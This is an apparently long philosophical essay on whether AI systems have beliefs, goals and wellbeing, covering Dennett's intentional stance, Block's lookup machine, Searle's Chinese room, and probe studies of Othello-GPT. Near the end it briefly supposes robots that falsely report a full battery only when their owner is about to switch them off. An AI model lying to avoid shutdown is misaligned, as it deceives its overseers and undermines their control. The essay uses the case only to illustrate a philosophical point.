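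Animals also make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. To allow for this, Bennett counts a situation as relevant if it resembles, to the animal's senses, one in which the animal could get food. The animal should then move in a way that would probably get it food if things were as they seem.

The same method helps a judge decide which goal to ascribe. Suppose a monkey gives a warning call when a leopard is nearby, and its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb. Bennett says the judge needs cases in which these two goals would lead to different behaviour. If the companions can use the information about the leopard in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of them would be useful, then only the first goal explains all the calls.

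This gives us a better reason to ascribe goals than convenience, because it would still hold if we knew all the chemistry. It also limits what successful prediction proves. Bennett distinguishes whether an animal wants food from whether there is a desire inside it. Successful prediction supports the claim that the animal wants food, without showing whether the noun "desire" names a thing.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy drew a related distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions. He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. In his view, ascribing a belief to a thermostat can be legitimate but of little use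 to an engineer who understands the mechanism. He thinks ascriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful when we don't know the structure.

Describing a system as wanting something can also be useful without being legitimate. An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. Lightning always wants the best way to the ground, he said, but sometimes it gets tricked into taking second-best paths, so you should give it a better and more obvious one. The advice is useful, but its talk of wanting doesn't seem to meet McCarthy's condition for legitimacy. Saying that a person wants to get home implies that she will try another road when she finds the first one closed, and perhaps remember the closure tomorrow, but the electrician implied nothing like that about lightning.

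### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Interpretationism is the view that having beliefs consists in being suitably interpretable as having them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain the philosopher William Child's distinction between two versions of this view. *Pure interpretationism* holds that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, while *supplemented interpretationism* adds further conditions. The pure version may imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that Dennett avoids this by adding the condition that beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

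Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a further condition to rule out marionettes. A skilled puppeteer could make a marionette behave in ways as complex as we like, but even an interpretationist would probably not credit it with beliefs. They think this is because every movement the marionette makes can be explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that particular movement. They would deny beliefs to any system of which this is true, including the characters in a novel and, more controversially, companies. When Microsoft sues Google, for example, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's actions.

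Dennett's condition brings back the worry about the Martians, because which explanation of a system is better may depend on who wants it. Suppose a player can predict a chess program only by looking for its best move, and an engineer then learns to predict it from its code. Under the 1971 definition, the program is an intentional system in relation to the player's strategy but not in relation to the engineer's. Ten years later, Dennett calls it intolerable that something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He says we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The engineer could still predict the program well by looking for its best move, even though she no longer needs to, so the program is still an intentional system.

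The judge should change her mind if someone discovers a simple enough mechanical explanation of the behaviour. Suppose she has been saying that Bennett's sea animal wants food, and a biologist shows that one chemical triggers one movement every time. Bennett quotes Dennett as agreeing that confirmation of a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against the intentional one. The simple rule covered the animal's behaviour before anyone knew about it, so the judge was wrong from the start. The Martians' calculation of Wall Street is different, because it is enormously longer than the intentional explanation it would replace.

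In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) concludes that being a cleverer observer doesn't stop anyone from using the intentional strategy. The example is an experiment by the physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson, who floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, which joined into snake-like structures that pumped water out at both ends. When a snake picked up a plastic bead, the bead blocked the flow at one end and the snake began to swim, collecting loose spheres and growing longer and faster. Aranson joked that it had a very bad temper, even though the physics is completely understood.

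This is true, but people can be tempted to use the strategy without gaining anything from it. The journalist who wrote that the snake seemed to hunt also called its course "unpredictable and eccentric". We can predict that the snake will go on collecting spheres by assuming it is hungry, but we can predict the same thing from the physics. A judge would want to know whether it goes round a barrier to reach the spheres, and whether it finds another route when she blocks the first.

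beim Graben also reads Dennett as saying that every true believer is predictable from the intentional stance, but that not everything predictable in this way is a true believer. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's statement that reliable predictability is all there is to it. Dennett does allow that the stance works a little on lightning, clams and apple trees, sometimes for the wrong reasons. But he calls the job of sorting the real believers from the rest Sisyphean, and thinks the differences are a matter of degree.

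Dennett also thinks that the more a system can do, the more we can learn about its insides from its success. A thermostat with one sensor and one switch could regulate the water in a tank just as well as the heat in a room, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If we give it eyes, let people tell it that they are cold, and have it buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it becomes much more complex inside and suits fewer other jobs. He concludes that his criterion demands a great deal of any system that meets it as fully as people do, even though it looks shallow.

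### From desires to wellbeing

Successful prediction doesn't show that a system is conscious or that anyone owes it anything, and Dennett meant his criterion to leave those questions open. But he also asked whether there are any "mental treasures that cannot be purchased with Intentional coin", meaning features of minds that don't follow from being an intentional system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, given some further premises, having desires can be enough for a system to have wellbeing, which means that its life can go better or worse for it in a way that others ought to take into account.

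Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character had a written backstory and a growing file of memories, which a language model used to plan the character's day. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it would be very hard to make sense of all these conversations without mentioning the party, so an interpretationist should accept that the character wanted to hold one.

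In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some artificial agents have desires.
2. A life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied.
3. Anything that can have something that is good in this way can have wellbeing, and nothing else is required.
4. So some artificial agents have wellbeing.

Successful prediction bears only on the first step, and supports it only if we take ascription to be more than a useful device. If it is merely convenient to say that the character wants a party, the same is true of saying that the party was good for it. And if several interpretations fit equally well, as they do for Armstrong and Mindermann's mice, what satisfies a system's desires on one interpretation may frustrate them on another.

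The second step is desire satisfactionism. One argument for this theory is that what is good for someone should have some connection to what they find attractive. Its main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and objective list theories, which count things like knowledge and achievement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think artificial agents could have wellbeing on these theories too, though they concede that if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, the agents they discuss probably don't feel any.

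Chris Heathwood, who defends desire satisfactionism, distinguishes being disposed to act to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only attraction contributes to wellbeing. This is a problem for anyone who starts from prediction, because behavior can be predictable without attraction. Someone with a compulsion to turn on every radio he sees is easy to predict, but he gains nothing from turning them on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might just be acting on reasoning about one's goals, rather than from compulsion or habit. If so, an agent that plans could have it. If attraction has to involve feeling, we can't detect it by predicting what the system does.

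The usual objection to the third step is that wellbeing requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe three possible reasons for this view. One is that only what affects our experience can be good or bad for us. They respond by imagining a machine that would give its user any experience she chose while her real desires went unsatisfied. Many people think a life in that machine would be worse, although it would feel better. Another reason is that every good that contributes to wellbeing involves consciousness. They reply that most theories of desire and knowledge don't require consciousness.

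The remaining reason is that an unconscious thing might have satisfied desires but still not be the sort of thing whose life can go well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond by imagining a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then giving it one experience, an unchanging white visual field. It seems odd that this would make its satisfied desires start to count. They also consider someone whose desires are satisfied while she is asleep and unconscious, and who may wake up better off. A defender of the consciousness requirement could reply that she only needs the capacity for consciousness. But then something could have wellbeing without ever having an experience, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this removes most of the appeal of requiring consciousness.

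The white field is a good objection to the view that any experience is enough. It is weaker against the view that the desires themselves must be conscious, so that the being must feel drawn to what it wants or mind not getting it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call it ad hoc to invent special kinds of desire that matter for wellbeing, but Heathwood already had a reason, unrelated to machines, to separate the desires that matter from those that don't.

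They don't claim to have proved their conclusion. They ask us to imagine an offer of ten dollars to press a button that will torture the person in a video, when there is a 90% chance that the person is really a robotic dummy. Pressing it would be wrong, and they think it reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. Someone who gave each of the argument's three premises a 50% chance, and treated them as independent, would reach 12.5% from this argument alone. If she could then predict the agent's behaviour from its goals so well that she became certain it had desires, the figure would rise to 25%, but predicting it even better would not raise the figure further.

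## Systems that behave as if they had beliefs and goals

By 1981 Dennett held that anything reliably predictable from the intentional stance is a believer. Several philosophers have tried to describe a machine or a body that would pass all of a judge's tests and still have no beliefs. One convincing example would refute the 1981 claim, but not Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system, because he allowed then that such a system might not really believe anything.

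### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that converses by typing. Programmers have listed every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It would respond sensibly to anything, and a judge could predict its replies by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

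By intelligence Block means having thought or reason, but his example also raises a problem for a criterion for belief. Suppose someone tells the machine that the shop is shut and later asks where to get milk. The machine suggests asking a neighbour. A person would say this because she remembered that the shop was shut, but the machine says it only because a programmer wrote that reply at that point in its list. If someone edits this one reply to recommend the shop, the machine will still answer other questions as if the shop were shut. By contrast, correcting a chess computer's working record of the board affects every later move that depends on it.

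A defender of the criterion could answer that the machine's place in the list carries the information that the shop is shut, since every conversation it can still reach is consistent with that. But that place stands for everything typed so far, and the machine can't take one fact from it and combine it with another. So it is doubtful that the machine has epistemic possession of anything. It doesn't weigh outcomes either, because the programmers did that when they wrote the replies.

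Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. But Block thinks the machine's fundamental problem is the lack of any richness in how it processes information, rather than copying. He says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and no programmer had ever thought of its replies. Block admits that he can't say what richness consists in, but he doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if they thought in quite different ways from us.

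### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Suppose the person talking to the machine can type any of 10,000 things at each turn. Over 20 turns, there are (10^4)^20, or 10^80, possible sequences. To store one reply for each sequence, the machine would need about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe.

Ordinary English allows far more than 10,000 remarks. Block guesses that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. He notes that the programmers could avoid a lot of duplication by storing only one reply to each remark. If the other person types fifty of the hundred sentences, only those fifty multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10^750 conversations.

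Block also extends the example to a robot that looks up its movements in a list, on the assumption that its senses can distinguish only finitely many stimuli. Even an eye that saw only a ten-by-ten grid of black and white dots could receive 2^100 different pictures, or about 10^30. A list covering every sequence of three pictures would need more than 10^90 entries.

Block thinks his objection holds despite these numbers. One imaginable exception refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, even if that exception is physically impossible. The same applies to Dennett if he is making that kind of claim about belief. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, takes him to be making such a claim, one we could know to be true without investigating any actual believers.

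Dennett made a different reply to Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed that sensible responses show intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is unclear. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but people might fail it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would break down on longer tasks.

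The concession weakens Dennett's position less than Block suggests. Dennett already thought that anything as versatile as a person must be complex inside, so he and Block can agree that a real machine which talks like Aunt Bertha is not a list. They disagree about whether this complexity is part of having beliefs or only something the behaviour gives us reason to expect.

The size of the list matters to a judge testing a real machine. With 10,000 possible remarks per turn, a list of a trillion entries would be full after three turns, and a fourth would need ten thousand times as many. If the machine keeps responding sensibly to remarks that nobody could have foreseen, she can rule out a pure list. She needs to choose unusual remarks, because most people's conversations are fairly alike. She also has to consider mixtures, such as Block's suggestion of combining a modest number of stored conversations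 with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. A sentence containing "father" might produce the question "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a judge wouldn't need to look inside. But Block says the programmers could get around questions about recent events by imitating a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Telling this Crusoe the news wouldn't expose the machine, because the programmers have listed that conversation too. The machine will fail when its hour is up, but Block points out that people couldn't keep a conversation going for five hundred years. If we grant him a complete list, it is hard to see which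 remark within the hour would give the machine away.

### A body controlled from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a computer on Mars that controls a human body with no brain. The computer has an enormous but finite set of instructions specifying what a typical person with a given history would do in response to any stimulation. The body therefore behaves exactly as a person would, but Peacocke, as quoted by Byrne, calls it "just a Martian marionette" and denies that it has any beliefs or desires.

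The objection seems to be that the computer making the decisions is outside the body. Byrne thinks this distance is misleading, because our opinion shouldn't change if we shrank the computer and put it inside the skull. The result would be a version of Block's machine with arms and legs, so anyone who still denies that it has beliefs is probably objecting to the list of instructions.

We can test the effect of distance separately by replacing the computer with a living brain. Suppose surgeons keep a woman's brain on Mars and connect it to her body on Earth by radio, and ignore the signal delay of at least three minutes each way. When her eyes detect rain, she puts up an umbrella because she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. She has this belief and desire despite the distance, but a judge who studies only her body leaves out part of the system that has them.

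Sometimes the part of a system that an observer has left out is a separate person. Block points out that a two-way radio gives sensible answers when somebody intelligent is at the other end, but that person has to hear the questions. In Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list, no signal from the conversation reaches the programmers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition on marionettes is that a puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain the movement. This condition would exclude a list if a programmer had thought about every entry, but not an identical list that had come about by accident.

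Byrne raises another difficulty for any condition that mentions puppeteers. Before ruling that the body is a marionette, the judge would have to know that the Martians controlling it are thinkers. They might be marionettes controlled from Venus, and the Venusians might be controlled from Pluto. An account of belief that depended on the answer would need to settle who has beliefs before it could say what it is to have them. This is a problem more for a philosophical account of belief than for a working judge. She can jam the radio link and see whether the body stops, or give the controller some news that the body could not have learned. If the body acts on the news, she has been studying the wrong system.

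### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a book of English rules for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols out. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are the answers. In one of Searle's stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. A reader can tell that the man didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. A program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale answered questions of this kind. With good enough rules, Searle could also answer correctly in Chinese, without knowing that the story had a hamburger in it. He concludes that a computer doesn't understand the story either, since it has nothing more than he has in the room.

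Searle's claim is much broader than Block's, which concerns only very simple processing. Block thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, but Searle thinks no program, however sophisticated, is enough for intentionality. A program only specifies what to do with symbols of certain shapes, he argues, and a symbol's shape doesn't make it about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his broader target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role.

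The most common response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese even though he, as only one part of it, doesn't. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. He argues that the system is now inside him, and since he still doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either.

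That last step needs more support, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's brain may weigh 1.4 kilograms, for example, while the man weighs much more. Searle considers the suggestion that his head now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but a defender of the systems reply would deny this. Searle objects that the defender's only evidence of understanding is the correct answers, and that whether correct answers show understanding is the point in dispute. He adds that we could also describe a stomach as processing information, though nobody thinks stomachs understand anything. Dennett's criterion at least excludes the stomach, because ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict digestion.

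The criterion also distinguishes Searle from the system. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. The reply might be a Chinese note urging everyone to leave, while Searle stays in his chair matching shapes. A judge who expects the note to make Searle run will be wrong, but she can predict the reply by supposing that the system has the information about the fire. She should therefore ascribe the information to the system and not to Searle. But a system that only exchanges notes does much less than a person, so on Dennett's account this is a weaker case of belief.

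Giving the system a body would remove some of that weakness. In the robot reply, the computer receives pictures from a camera and controls arms and legs, so news of a fire could make the robot leave the building. Searle answers by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. This again shows what the man inside understands, but the two sides disagree about whether the robot understands more than he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that a sophisticated robot could have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding language at all.

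Searle concedes that it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to ascribe intentionality to a robot that has a simulated human brain and behaves just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should stop doing so if we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. So he accepts successful prediction as evidence, but disagrees with Dennett about what can outweigh it. Discovering a program gives us no reason to withdraw the ascription unless we are already convinced that programs are insufficient for intentionality. Supporters of artificial intelligence have not settled on one answer to Searle, however, and a review of his later work in the London Review of Books remarks on how little they agreed about where his argument goes wrong.

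### Original and derived intentionality

Searle thinks that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Jafarov (2019) lists three categories in Searle's account: intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle says words have derived intentionality, grounded in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. Other writers call the intrinsic kind "original". As-if intentionality is only a manner of speaking, as when Dennett's electrician said lightning wants the best way to the ground. If Searle is right, a judge's success shows at most that a machine behaves as if it had beliefs.

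Dennett replied in 1987 with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain state, which its owners treat as meaning that a quarter is there. If a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, they say it has made a mistake. If the machine is then shipped to Panama, that country's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 also put it into the same state, because American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. If a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the machine to accept these coins, the state now means that a quarter-balboa is there, even though nothing inside the machine has changed, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake.

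Most of Dennett's opponents would accept this, since they think the machine's states have only derived intentionality. He argues that people are in the same position. Suppose someone wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect her capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and because she is asleep, it has to make its own plans. Some of these plans could take a century, and some might turn out to be against her interests. If the robot's intentionality is derived because she built it for her own purposes, then human intentionality is derived too, since on the biologist Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, natural selection built our bodies to preserve our genes.

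Dennett argues that real purposes can come from genes and natural selection, though neither has thoughts, because selection can favour a design for a reason that nothing represents. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He concludes that human beliefs have no deeper source of meaning than the robot's states do. Where the evidence about a function supports two interpretations equally, he thinks there is no further fact about which is correct.

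This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that artefacts can't have beliefs because somebody made them for a purpose. Unlike a written word, which depends on people continuing to read it, the robot could carry on with its plans if everyone forgot why it existed. The reply is weaker against Searle, who says in his 1980 paper that an artefact could think if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain. He objects to the robot because a program runs it, not because it has a designer. But he doesn't say which causal powers matter, so we can't use them to decide whether an unfamiliar machine thinks.

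### Having the right history

The drinks machine illustrates a more general problem about error. A frog will snap at a lead pellet because its eye sends the same signal for a pellet as for a fly. The frog has false information if the signal means "fly", but true information if it means "small dark moving thing". We could remove any mistake in this way, by adding more alternatives to what the signal means. Dennett's criterion requires the judge to say what information the frog has, but the judge can't use it to choose between the two descriptions here, because both predict that the frog will snap.

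Ruth Millikan argues that history settles what such states are about. In her 1984 account, a state's function depends on what past selection favoured it for doing. The frog's ancestors got food by detecting flies, not lead pellets, so a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. A drinks machine can acquire a function similarly when somebody selects it for a job. Something without a suitable history would have states that made it move, but those states would have no functions and so couldn't be information or goals.

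Fred Dretske looks for the relevant history within the individual's life. Suppose a rat repeatedly hears a tone just before food arrives. One of its internal states comes to make it approach the food tray because that state indicates food. The state has acquired a function through the rat's own learning, without anyone assigning it. Dretske thinks we need beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an animal has learned, and he denies that there are innate beliefs. On his view, a newly hatched cuckoo doesn't roll the other eggs out of the nest because it wants to be rid of its rivals. He applied the same standard to machines, and told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality as it learned but couldn't have it when it was created.

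The philosopher Jerry Fodor objects that Dretske needs a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it can be wrong. If a rat expects food after a tone and none comes, it may have made an error, or it may still be learning what the tone indicates. Any place to draw the line looks arbitrary. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state a function, selection over many generations should be able to do the same for an innate state.

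The standard counterexample to both accounts is an accidental duplicate. In Donald Davidson's 1987 version, lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets his friends and goes back to work on his articles. Natural selection didn't shape it, and it has never learned anything. Millikan accepts that, on her account, it has no beliefs. On Dretske's account, it has none until it learns something for itself. Davidson also denied that his copy would have thoughts.

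Many people find this hard to accept, because a judge could predict the copy as well as she could have predicted Davidson. However, she would have to ignore Dennett's advice about using a system's biography and use Davidson's instead, because the copy has had no experiences and its true biography would lead her to expect it to know nothing. Block's view also favours the copy. He counts an accidentally produced list as unintelligent because of how it works, so he should count the copy as intelligent, since it processes information exactly as Davidson did.

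Those who think belief requires a certain history can reply that the copy is absurdly improbable, and that a theory of how actual animals come to represent things needn't cover it. But Block's machine is at least as improbable, so anyone who uses it to show that behaviour isn't enough for belief can't dismiss the copy just because it will never exist. It seems more reasonable to use history to decide what a state is about when behaviour leaves this open, without requiring it for belief.

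### If only conscious states count

According to a strong version of the theory that intentionality depends on consciousness, only conscious states are about things in their own right. Its defenders can still say that a sleeping person believes that Paris is in France, because she would become aware of the belief if somebody woke her and asked. This reasoning doesn't apply to a machine with no experience, because it can't become aware of a belief.

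Attempts to explain aboutness through causes and functions have had trouble selecting a single meaning, as with the frog. Supporters of the consciousness view often appeal to this failure, according to a comment in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* Someone who consciously thinks about a fly does seem to be thinking about a fly, not about something that is either a fly or a pellet, so perhaps the experience of thinking determines what the thought is about.

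An example from Dennett makes this less convincing. He imagines people who use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. They know no chemistry, and all the glug they have encountered is methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They would be mistaken if "glug" meant methane and right if it meant any gaseous hydrocarbon, but nothing in their past use favours either meaning. These people are conscious, and they may feel quite sure what they mean. But it is hard to see how that feeling could determine which meaning is correct, since they have never had any reason to distinguish the two gases.

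If the consciousness view is nevertheless right, every test of a machine, including moving the cheese, making the floor icy or comparing a goal with a simpler rule, could show only that the machine behaves as if it had beliefs and goals. A higher score would be evidence of real beliefs and goals only if it were also evidence of consciousness, which is the question Dennett hoped to set aside. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, describes Searle as holding that consciousness has a "subjective ontology", meaning roughly that it exists only from the point of view of whoever has it. If so, no outside measurement could observe it directly, and the judge would have to rely on some theory of which physical systems are conscious.

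But her predictions wouldn't change. Suppose two robots have the same program, training and behaviour, and only one is conscious. Each tells its owner that the battery is full when it is nearly empty, but only when the owner is about to switch it off. On the consciousness view, only the conscious robot can be lying, but the owner of either robot should still check the battery herself.

### What to check besides behaviour

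Suppose a judge has spent a month predicting a warehouse robot's movements by assuming that it wants to deliver parcels and knows where they are. If Block's example worries her, she should find out how the robot produces those movements. She could close several aisles in a combination nobody would have planned for, then look for a record of parcel locations that the robot uses in many different decisions. A long list of prepared responses would fail on new combinations, so this check could show her where her predictions will stop working.

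Peacocke's example gives an observer a reason to check where a robot's decisions are made. If the robot stops when she cuts its radio link, the information and goals she ascribed to it may belong to a larger system, or to a person controlling it remotely. She should then base her predictions on what that controller knows, which may include things the robot's own sensors could never detect.

Someone who agrees with Dretske or Millikan also needs to know how a delivery robot came to work as it does. Suppose its developers rewarded it whenever its scanner read the label at a customer's door. A month of ordinary deliveries wouldn't show whether its goal is to deliver parcels or to scan labels, but the two goals would lead to different behaviour if a loose label were lying by the door. Knowing how the robot was rewarded gives an observer a reason to test that case. This history may not settle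 which goal the robot has, because a reward for scanning labels could still have produced a robot that aims to deliver parcels.

A warehouse manager might predict what a robot will do by assuming that it wants to deliver things. Searle would have her check whether a program produces the robot's behavior. She presumably knows that already, and knowing it won't improve her predictions. If only conscious states count as intentional, she would need to find out whether the robot is conscious, but no agreed test exists for that. She can still use her predictions to run the warehouse, but on the consciousness view she can't say that the robot literally wants to deliver anything until she knows whether it is conscious.

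## Looking inside a system for the three components

A manager who opens up the warehouse robot will find motors, sensors and many numbers, but no part labelled with the goal of delivering parcels. Her month of good predictions doesn't show how all this works, a limit Dennett accepted in 1971. But he also suggested a way to get from describing a system's information and goals to identifying a mechanism, using a comparison with borrowing money.

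Dennett says that a theorist who calls something inside a system a signal, a message or a command "takes out a loan of intelligence". A message is no use unless something reads it, so the theory now contains an unexplained reader. The theorist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that does the reader's job without having to understand anything. Skinner refused to use such language at all, but Dennett recommends it as the most promising way to discover a system's internal design, provided that somebody eventually finds the mechanism.

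Programmers in 1971 could explain a program's apparent intelligence in mechanical terms because they had written the program. The developers of a trained neural network can also see the whole mechanism, but they don't know which of its numbers, if any, count as messages. Finding out would have a practical use, since knowing how a system stores its information would help them predict where it will fail. Some philosophers also think the answer bears on whether the system has beliefs at all. According to *representationalism*, a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states that carry content and play the right causal role.

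### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact off a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a chess network represents d8 as empty. They run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations and whether d8 was empty, and train the probe on most of these records. If the probe is then right about the positions they held back, the activations carry information about d8. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it can find only information that the network encodes fairly directly. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of computation, so it can find information encoded in more complicated ways.

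A probe can succeed even though the network never uses the information the probe finds. For example, if a chess program kept one record of the board for display and another for choosing moves, a probe would work on the display record. A nonlinear probe may also compute some of the information itself. The moves played so far determine the position, so a powerful enough probe might work out the position from activations that encode only the moves.

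An *intervention* deals with the first problem. The researchers alter the activations until the probe's reading changes, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output changes to match the new reading. They need to specify beforehand which output would match, because almost any large change to the activations will have some effect.

### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known use of both methods is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change several squares, but a list of moves doesn't include these changes.

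The model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Nothing in its training data described the board or the rules, or stated that B4 is next to C4. On new games, the move it ranked first was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a crow that calls out moves during a game. If nearly all the moves were legal, the players would start to think the crow was keeping track of the board.

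The network might instead have memorised many games. To test this, Li and colleagues retrained it without one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Some test boards could also arise from the other three openings, but the network receives only moves, and these sequences were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached at any layer.

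| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control. Its activations preserve some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe couldn't accurately reconstruct the board from them, so the probe's accuracy on the trained network wasn't due to the probe alone.

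For the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one changed square, such as a white disc turned black. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, because the network partly reversed it using information from earlier layers. If there were ten legal moves on the altered board, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the legal moves it had missed plus the illegal ones it had included. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the network made 0.12 errors on average, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nothing like these boards had appeared in the network's training, so its predictions couldn't have come from memory of what usually follows them.

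*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the remaining worry that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the model, and credits Neel Nanda and colleagues with resolving it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy was over 99% from the fourth layer on, and editing the board along these directions changed the predicted moves as before. A judge who looked only for a linear record of black and white would have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear record of the board.

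### Legal moves without a wish to win

Othello-GPT has information about the board and is sensitive to the rules, but it has no goal of winning. Its training games contained only random moves, so its best prediction was to give every legal move the same probability. Someone who predicted its moves by expecting it to play well would do no better than guessing among the legal moves.

Li and colleagues found evidence of this difference inside the networks. They changed each network's representation of one square at a time and measured how much its confidence in a move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned from people who consider the whole board.

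That still doesn't show that the second network wants to win, since it might only be imitating people who do. Testing it on a position where experts usually blunder would help to distinguish these possibilities. A network that wanted to win and could identify the better move should play it, while an imitator should blunder as the experts do.

If the first network has a goal at all, it is something like naming legal moves. But we get the same predictions whether we say that it wants to name legal moves or just that it names them. This makes the network a poor candidate for an intentional system, even though researchers have identified the information inside it more clearly than they have for most good candidates.

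### A bag of heuristics

An intervention shows that a network uses its record of the board, but not how it produces that record. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the method and found many small rules, each covering a few squares. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Some neurons each detect a few of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. Others respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are almost never available early in the game.

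Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had no single concise procedure, although they couldn't rule one out. Commenters on their post doubted that one was available, because working out the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers. One commenter added that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks in parallel.

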